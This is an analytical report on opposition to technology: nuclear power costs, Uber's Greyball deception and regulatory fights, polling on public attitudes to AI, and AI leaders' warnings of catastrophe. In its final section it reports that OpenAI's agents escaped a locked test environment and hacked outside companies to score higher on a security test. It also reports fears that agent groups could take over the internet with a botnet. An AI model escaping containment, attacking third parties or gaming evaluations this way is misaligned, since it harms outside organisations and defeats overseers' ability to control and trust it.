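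Kolb replies that opposition helped make reactors expensive. German licensing officials, afraid of losing in court, tried to answer every conceivable safety objection before issuing a permit, and the wait for permits grew. He cites a 1981 German study that put the cost of nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 pfennigs without delays from court orders and changes in safety requirements. He also cites American research from the same year, which found that stricter standards had doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work.

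The German estimate is the best available measure of how much opposition added to the cost of nuclear power, but it is probably too high. It includes every change in safety requirements, even those that regulators would have made without protest because they had found real faults. Opposition could still raise costs substantially, but probably by less than the factor of 2.4 that the study implies.

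Slow demand also hit countries that went on building. Dependence on imported fuel does not easily explain why France persisted, because West Germany also had a strong motive to build. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, West Germany imported 58% of its energy and France 75%. Kolb found no meaningful link between import dependence and cuts to nuclear programs. Kitschelt considered another economic theory, that governments protect nuclear power where the country has no strong oil companies. This fits France and the United States, but not West Germany and Sweden, which retreated even though their energy industries were weak, like France's.

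It took both protest and weak demand to stop the nuclear station at Wyhl. Without the 1975 site occupation, Badenwerk would probably have finished the station before anyone noticed that the demand forecast was wrong. Even after the occupation, the state would probably have resumed construction when it won its appeal in 1982 if demand had grown by 7% a year. Cost better explains most of the canceled American orders, but Shoreham is an exception because LILCO had already built the plant and held a license to run it. Delay is therefore likely to do the most damage to projects that are losing their commercial case, and much less to projects whose backers would still want them five years late.

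Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, but opinion and policy elsewhere have moved back toward nuclear power. A majority of Americans opposed it in 2016, but by 2025 about six in ten favored it. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025, and Sweden, which voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, is now offering state loans for new reactors.

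## Uber's defiance of city rules

Uber, whose app connects passengers with drivers who use their own cars, repeatedly opened in cities in the early 2010s before officials had decided whether to allow it. Its opponents therefore had no approval period in which to stop it, whereas opponents of a nuclear reactor have the years a utility spends getting permission. Most American states then rewrote the law to suit Uber, and its success is the best evidence that coercive tactics can work.

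Uber coerced governments more than customers. Cities could no longer refuse Uber in practice, while passengers got rides that were cheaper and quicker than taxis. Passengers could also delete the app whenever they liked, whereas European shoppers could not opt out of Monsanto's soy.

### Portland and Greyball

In December 2014 Uber began carrying passengers in Portland, Oregon, without permits. The city sued, and Uber agreed to stop on December 21. Uber returned four months later with a permit under a trial scheme, and permanent rules allowing ride-hailing took effect in January 2016. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) projected that taxis and apps together would provide almost 7 million rides in the city that year.

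In those first weeks, city officers had tried to book rides to check on the company, and drivers kept canceling. The city learned why in March 2017, when the New York Times revealed Greyball, software that Uber used to keep officials from getting rides and catching its drivers. The Portland Bureau of Transportation found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied city officers 29 rides in two weeks. Uber had also used Greyball in Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, and in Australia, China, Italy and South Korea, according to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks to Dodge a Lot of Its Regulators* (2017).

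DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017) reports that Uber promised within days to stop using the software against regulators. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, but Portland imposed no fine. By then Uber was a licensed company that many residents relied on, so banning it would have hurt them too.

### Riders and state legislatures

Uber often responded to proposed city rules it disliked by adding a button to its app that let riders send objections to the city government (Culpepper and Thelen, *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, 2020). In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to the app that showed New Yorkers a 25-minute wait, and the city dropped the plan within a week. In US states where ride-hailing companies rallied riders, legalization became more likely, but so did stricter rules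 to protect passengers.

When a city held firm, Uber and its smaller rival Lyft asked the state to overrule it. According to NELP's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a critical report by labor advocates, the two companies persuaded the vast majority of states to overrule cities within four years. States also had ordinary reasons to step in, because they already regulated insurance and many trips cross city limits.

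### Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint-based criminal background checks for ride-hailing drivers, as it already did for taxi drivers. Uber wanted as few hurdles as possible for new drivers, because about half of them quit within a year. Ride-hailing companies financed a petition that forced a referendum, Proposition 1, on repealing the requirement.

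Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million, while the main opposition group spent about $125,000, according to Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). The companies offered free rides to the polls and texted their users for support, methods that had worked in almost every other American city, according to Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball*. They lost the May 7, 2016 vote by 48,673 to 38,539, according to The Texas Tribune, after spending over $200 for each vote they won. Lee Leffingwell, a former mayor who spoke for the campaign, blamed confusing ballot wording.

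Both companies left Austin two days later. "We held the election that they said they wanted," said Ann Kitchen, the council member behind the rule. Uber said it could not operate under the requirement, but it was operating in Houston, which also required fingerprints, so the departure looks like a warning to other cities. David Butts, who ran the opposing campaign, thought Uber had meant to make an example of Austin, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?* Uber has since made a similar threat in California, warning that it would end a service for teenagers if the state required fingerprint checks, according to Edelman's *Teen Safety, Uber’s Protests, and the Democratic Process*.

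Austin was without Uber and Lyft for a year. Several small apps that accepted the checks moved in, including the nonprofit RideAustin, which reached 59,000 rides a week. Then the state legislature passed House Bill 100, with more than two-thirds of each chamber in favor. It replaced all local rules with a state permit costing $5,000 a year and an annual background check without fingerprints. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 29, 2017, promising to override Austin's "burdensome, wrong-headed regulatory barriers" whenever he could (Texas Public Radio, *Uber and Lyft Return After Abbott Gives Green Light to Statewide Ride-Hailing Rules*, 2017). The Texas Tribune reported that 41 other states already had comprehensive laws of this kind.

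Uber and Lyft resumed service the same day. In the week beginning June 4, RideAustin gave only 22,000 rides, and on June 5 a competitor called Fare announced it was leaving the city, according to The Texas Tribune. Discounts drew some riders back. Only 17% of eligible voters had taken part in the referendum, so many of the returning riders had probably not voted on the checks.

Uber's opponents in Austin won the vote despite enormous campaign spending against them. Uber lost the money it had spent on the campaign and a year's business in the city, but then a state law overrode the city's rules.

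### What defiance cost

London came closest to shutting Uber out. In September 2017 the regulator, Transport for London (TfL), refused to renew the company's license. Its reasons included weak checks on drivers and Uber's account of its use of Greyball, according to JURIST's *London revokes Uber’s license to operate* (2017). More than 300,000 people signed a petition against the decision within six hours. The law allowed Uber to keep operating while it appealed, so Londoners never lost the service.

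The refusal still had lasting effects. In June 2018 a magistrate gave Uber a 15-month license with conditions, and TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* credits the original refusal with improving the company's culture and governance. TfL then granted a two-month license, but in November 2019 it refused Uber again. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) cites a "pattern of failures." A judge granted 18 months in 2020, and TfL granted two and a half years in 2022, The Independent reported. The current license runs to March 2027, according to the Institute of Licensing's *Uber granted fresh operating licence by Transport for London 'with conditions'* (2024). London licenses normally last five years. By keeping Uber's shorter, TfL gave itself a new chance to block the company each time one expired, which Portland never had.

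Customers punished Uber faster, but with less lasting effect. Their anger had little to do with city rules. In January 2017 New York taxi drivers stopped serving Kennedy airport to protest President Trump's ban on travelers from several mainly Muslim countries. Uber kept running there and switched off its higher peak fares, which looked to many people like strikebreaking. Uber reported in its 2019 prospectus that hundreds of thousands of users left within days, under the slogan #DeleteUber. They could leave easily because Lyft offered nearly the same service. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, quit one of Trump's advisory councils that week. Uber's share of US ride-hailing spending fell from 84% at the start of the year to 77% by the end of May, according to the data company Second Measure, but years later it still had about three-quarters of the market.

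Kalanick resigned that June after major investors demanded it. Greyball was one of the company's many problems, which also included complaints of sexual harassment and a lawsuit over self-driving technology. His departure is therefore weak evidence that defying regulators endangers a chief executive, although he might have kept his job longer if the company had had fewer enemies.

Rules on drivers and vehicles have lasted longest. New York, which had backed down in 2015, froze most new licenses for ride-hailing cars in August 2018 and later extended the freeze. That December it set minimum pay for drivers at $17.22 an hour after expenses. Gerstein and Gong point out that cities can set such standards without deciding whether drivers are employees. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay. California passed a law in 2019 that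 would have made most drivers employees, but Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt themselves, and 59% of voters approved it in 2020. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, reports that companies have continued to run similar campaigns from state to state.

None of these setbacks made Uber give up its basic business. It is unclear how much of its success came from coercion and how much from offering a service people liked. Portland found no evidence that Lyft had used anything like Greyball, and Lyft benefited from the same permissive state laws. But Lyft also entered cities without permission, and it stayed much smaller. Entering cities early and illegally probably helped Uber a great deal, because it won riders before officials could act. Deceiving inspectors may have gained it only a few weeks in each city.

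### When the shield fails

Culpepper and Thelen call the protection that users give a company "platform power." Once many people rely on a company every day, politicians expect them to be angry at anyone who interferes with it. Politicians therefore avoid strict rules, even if the company never lobbies them. In this case, the expected backlash restrains the government and protects the company.

They expect the protection to fail in two situations. One is a direct conflict between users and the company. In 2013, for example, Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through Google, Facebook and others, and the European Parliament strengthened a privacy law it was already drafting. The other is a dispute that leads people to think as citizens rather than consumers. In Denmark, a trade union paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman," whose colleagues and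 mother-in-law show him how untaxed rides undermine the welfare state. The videos had 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million. Uber left Denmark in 2017, after a new law required taxi equipment such as fare meters, and returned only in 2025.

Users must also live where the decision is made if they are to help a platform politically. New York politicians had little to fear from customers of the home-rental company Airbnb because most were visitors, while the tenants and hotel workers who opposed it were local voters. Culpepper and Thelen think courts and competition authorities are the greatest threat to platforms because these bodies do not depend on voters. They doubt that angry consumers can restrain a company for long, because consumers forget.

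Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, give riders a smaller role. In their account, Uber first ignored the taxi rules, which remained law, and then won separate, looser rules for itself. They describe the politics as a contest among elites, chiefly Uber and the taxi industry. Riders and drivers had no independent power and depended on others to speak for them. In city halls and legislatures, Uber often organized them. Drivers gained less from this than riders did, so lawyers took drivers' complaints to court, but had not succeeded by 2018. On this view, riders' support should stop protecting Uber when riders' or drivers' interests diverge from Uber's and another organized group takes up their cause, as the Danish union did.

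Texas fits this second account better. Uber lost among the voters who turned out in Austin but won in the state legislature, which would be odd if its power came mainly from local users. New York's retreat in 2015 fits Culpepper and Thelen's account, which can also explain why a London regulator was willing to act against a popular app. Both accounts are consistent with the later rules on pay for drivers, whose interests differ most from the company's.

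### Whether chatbot users would protect AI companies

AI companies have enough users for the theory to apply to them. If a government blocked ChatGPT today, a great many of them would complain. This kind of block has happened once, on a small scale, in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the chatbot there for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and controls. ChatGPT's popularity did not prevent this, but the service was only four months old and few people depended on it.

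This protection doesn't cover much of what people oppose in AI. Voters lost rides when their city barred Uber, but residents who vote against a data center can keep using ChatGPT every day, because it runs just as well on computers elsewhere. Like Airbnb, an AI company has its customers in one place and its opponents in another. Data centers also turn AI into a dispute about electricity bills, and Culpepper and Thelen observe that nobody loves their electricity company and that customers want the state to keep it in check.

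A limit on training more powerful models would not take away anything people already use, and few will lobby for a product they have never tried. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI are in a similar position to taxi drivers, but they are spread across many more occupations and electoral districts. Chatbot users can also switch to a rival within minutes, as some have done in protest, so a rule that hurts a single company need not anger them much. User support should therefore protect AI companies well against rules that would remove or spoil popular apps across the industry, but poorly against limits on building sites or future models.

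Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one's rules, is the part of Uber's strategy that AI companies can most easily copy, and they have already tried to use it against state AI laws. But when Texas overrode Austin's rules, residents got a service back, as Uber and Lyft were both running again on the day the governor signed the bill. If legislators override a town's decision, its residents get a data center they voted against and perhaps some tax revenue.

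## What surveys show about public attitudes to AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, distrust the people who run AI companies and want the government to regulate them, but few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Concern, distrust, support for regulation and the importance people give AI have moved differently since 2023, though headlines often merge them into one story of a public turning against AI.

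### Concern

Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its newest results, published in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The survey included 3,488 adults who answered on June 22–28, and its margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

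Nearly all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release. Concern has barely changed since, although the models have become far more capable. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
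| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64, which is largely why overall concern looks steady. Worry about jobs may explain some of the rise among younger adults. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and 73% do now.

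The polling company Gallup runs a yearly survey with Bentley University that asks whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought so in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Pew and Gallup trends show that adults as a whole are about as wary of AI as they were in 2023. These trends don't support the conclusion of *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026), a compilation from May, that every available measure points to a collapse in public opinion. That conclusion fits young people better. Alberto cites a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in which excitement about AI had fallen 14 points in a year, to 22%, while anger had risen 9 points, to 31%.

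Many Americans also fear that AI could end in catastrophe. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Asked to choose, 48% said AI is "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. The timing probably raised these numbers. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had quit the week before, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives," and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slowdown.

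### Distrust of the companies

Distrust of AI companies has also stayed level overall. In February 2026, 59% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. People trust the leaders of AI companies even less. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none.

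In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were doubtful about the companies. By 2026, the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, most likely because Donald Trump had returned to the White House. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

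Alberto describes AI as a bipartisan problem. That was true of general concern in 2025, when Pew found the parties one point apart, but it is becoming less true of trust. A wider split would give the industry's opponents a party ready to campaign for them, but would make it harder for them to win the votes from both parties that major federal laws usually need.

People who distrust AI's leaders may still believe their warnings about its dangers. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

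### Support for regulation

Large majorities favor regulation in almost any form that pollsters describe. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In a May survey reported in Politico's *Poll* (2026), even among 2024 Trump voters, only 13% wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market.

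Such questions let people favor safety standards without saying what they would give up for them or who should write the rules. The Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tried to measure those choices in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study released in July. They commissioned an online survey in December 2025 of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

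The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out how much each feature counts. For each of three fields (the workplace, policing and warfare), respondents read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then saw three pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating it. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

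Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. The proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, so the result works out to roughly 60 to 40 for safety when the aims differed. That is a clear preference, but much narrower than Quinnipiac's 86 to 9. Some of the difference may come from careless answers, since Lundgren and Tallberg's main analysis included people who failed an attention check, but most of it is probably because people also want innovation.

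| Country | Aim of the rules | Who should write them | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, by a small margin | International |
| China | No clear preference, leaning to safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
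| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three fields. However, people did not clearly prefer governments to firms on workplace issues, and they cared most about international rules when the subject was warfare. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so most people seem to prefer a rule they find imperfect to no rule.

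Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulation in general was higher among people who saw AI as risky and people who knew more about AI. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that an AI company could become much better liked without reducing the demand for rules.

The study warns that governments that prioritize rapid innovation and self-regulation may face more public resistance. It identifies the American approach as furthest from what citizens, including Americans, want. But the experiment measured which rules people prefer and could not measure how hard they would fight for them.

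Many Americans are also unsure who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were not sure. The question did not mention overriding state AI laws, so the 52% is not direct evidence of support for that, though companies that want Congress to do it can cite the figure. Most of the same respondents thought the government had regulated AI too little.

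### Salience

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that 31% named an economic problem in September 2026, including 13% who named the cost of living. According to a figure circulating in early 2026, AI made up under 0.5% of answers to questions of this kind.

In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, fielded between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This higher figure doesn't show that salience grew twelvefold in a few months, because people are much more likely to mention AI when they name two issues than when they name one.

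The November poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor was an even weaker test, since a voter can call any number of things a major factor. AI does worse when voters have to choose between issues. A week before the election, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. AI has probably become more salient since 2025, but these polls can't show by how much, and AI still ranks below the issues that usually decide national elections.

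People may also expect the harm to fall on somebody else. In the Bentley survey, 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs within ten years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. If personal worry keeps rising at this rate, AI could become an economic issue for many voters, and as salient as other economic issues already are.

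### China and other countries

Americans were more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about it, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). The contrast with China has been especially large. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

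In Lundgren and Tallberg's data from December 2025, China was among the three countries where people agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, alongside Britain and the United States. But Chinese and Indian respondents had the weakest preference for safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries want the growth that technology brings. Chinese respondents therefore appear to want the state to manage AI but not slow it down.

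Both sets of Chinese figures call for some caution, because online panels tend to miss poorer and rural people and because, in an authoritarian state, saying that AI requires government regulation is also the politically safe answer. Public enthusiasm may still make it easier for Beijing than for Washington to push AI into daily life. It is less useful for predicting what would happen after an accident, since Chinese citizens who changed their minds would have few elections or independent courts through which to impose consequences.

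AI is probably a low public priority almost everywhere. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which people in 107 countries named their country's most important problem. In the median country, 23% named the economy, more than twice the share for work, politics or safety, the next most common answers.

### Why people use what they distrust

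OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in the same month that Politico's poll found widespread fear of extinction. The contrast partly reflects different populations. Pew found in February that 44% of US adults, fewer than 120 million people, had used ChatGPT, so the great majority of OpenAI's users must live in other countries. People in many of those countries are less worried about AI.

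In the United States, concern about AI has not fallen as chatbot use has grown. Pew found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 (the wording changed slightly), and about a quarter of adults use them daily. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet opinion has soured most among the youngest of them. In the Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29, excitement about AI fell 18 points in a year even among daily users, so unfamiliarity can't be the main cause of the decline.

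People seem to judge chatbots as a tool separately from AI's effect on the country. Pew found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought they hurt it. Of the same people, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally and 23% expected it to be good. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a similar pattern in an April Fox News poll. Voters who thought AI hurts outnumbered those who thought it helps by 50 points on privacy and 35 points on jobs, but by only 5 points on their daily lives.

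Heavy use of AI is poor evidence that people don't mean their criticism of it. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. Someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs would not save any by giving up a chatbot, and might fall behind colleagues who kept theirs. That person can sensibly keep using one while voting for rules that would bind everyone.

The gap shows that general unease about AI has not led large numbers of people to stop using it. An AI company can expect to lose few customers over that unease unless it gives them a reason to switch to a rival.

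### What the answers are worth

Small changes in wording can move these results by more than several years of news. The clearest example is the fear of extinction.

| Poll | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
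| YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* | Concern that some technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The September warnings may account for part of the difference between the top and bottom rows. The rest probably comes from differences in what people were agreeing to, since someone can be concerned about an event, or see a moderate risk of it, while thinking it unlikely. The lowest figure is the best starting point for estimating how many Americans expect extinction.

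Support for a pause also depends on the options offered. In the Politico poll, which gave two options, 48% chose to pause development. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Offering a neutral answer also affects the results. Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed to a local data center, but the figure was 49% when Annenberg let people say "neither."

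Some answers are more stable. In February, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after a month of alarming news, Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought so in a separate poll.

Many people hold these opinions without having thought much about AI. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reported that 45% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Yet 70% agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes. A campaign on either side could build a majority from these answers, which don't strictly contradict each other. Knowing more about AI would not necessarily make people more favorable to the industry. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey,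 people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI supported regulation more than others did.

The link between opinion and action is weaker still. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought that AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not put AI among their top two issues. Some may have given a dramatic answer that they don't really believe. Others may believe it but think the danger is distant, or that nothing they do will matter.

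Voters who do care about AI have had no obvious way to show it in a national election. When NBC News (2026) asked in March which party was better at handling AI, 20% of voters said the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 33% said neither was good and 24% said they were about the same. In the local votes of November 2026, by contrast, people could vote against a data center without choosing a party.

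## AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe and job loss

AI company leaders have predicted many of the harms that worry voters. Since 2023 they have warned of human extinction, mass unemployment and AI systems that escape control, while building more powerful models every year. Their warnings have become more urgent over time, which suggests that frightening the public has not brought them a quick penalty.

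### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity" (Serazio, 2026, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*). That May, leading scientists and company chiefs signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and listed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

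In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could "soon" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 20%, according to Sharp's summary in *Some of All Fears* (2026). The following January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction."

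In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a new model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software against it. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that biological risks might soon follow. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published that month by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards.

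On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a security test. Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, then said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

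A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, warning that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A first-day count by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, listed 546 people at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3%) and 199 at Google (2%). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants AI development stopped, thought it was too mild.

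On September 8, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that his post had 142 million views within two days. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that within ten years at over 10%.

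In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that Saturday, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company, then companies in democracies would agree on limits, and finally democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

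In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to build its own successors and control the pace of the most advanced development generally. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable."

### Why they say it

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the leaders mean what they say. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. To show that the fear extends beyond the companies, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation.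 More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some people have also risked their own money to speak freely, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who could have lost about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left.

This evidence rules out the crudest theory, that executives invented the danger to sell shares. It is less useful for explaining why a company emphasizes a long-held fear at a particular time.

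Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both true and good advertising. A technology powerful enough to end civilization also sounds capable of routine office work. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the 2023 letter, and by October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio adds that the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, which makes his theory hard to refute because it fits both honest and cynical executives. The theory's testable claim is that warnings make AI more attractive. The experiments below suggest that they make it less attractive to ordinary readers, but nobody seems to have run such an experiment on investors.

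*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests a different financial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend so heavily that an industry-wide slowdown could relieve their finances. But in early November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. That weakens the idea that it was already using safety as an excuse to economize. It also makes the company look hypocritical, although Amodei has consistently argued that slowing down requires coordination. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he disclosed a delay in training at the end of the month. Because a delay can cost money, it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

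In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares should help decide how fast everyone develops AI.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the broadest case against the warnings in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. In sociology, a "moral panic" is a public outcry far larger than the harm behind it, in which authorities usually scapegoat a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this pattern is inverted in AI, because the industry's own elite spreads the alarm. They say the alarm helps AI companies by advertising their products' power, drawing attention away from present harms, and strengthening the companies' influence over regulation. They add that it encourages people to blame an autonomous "AI" for what particular companies have chosen to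 do.

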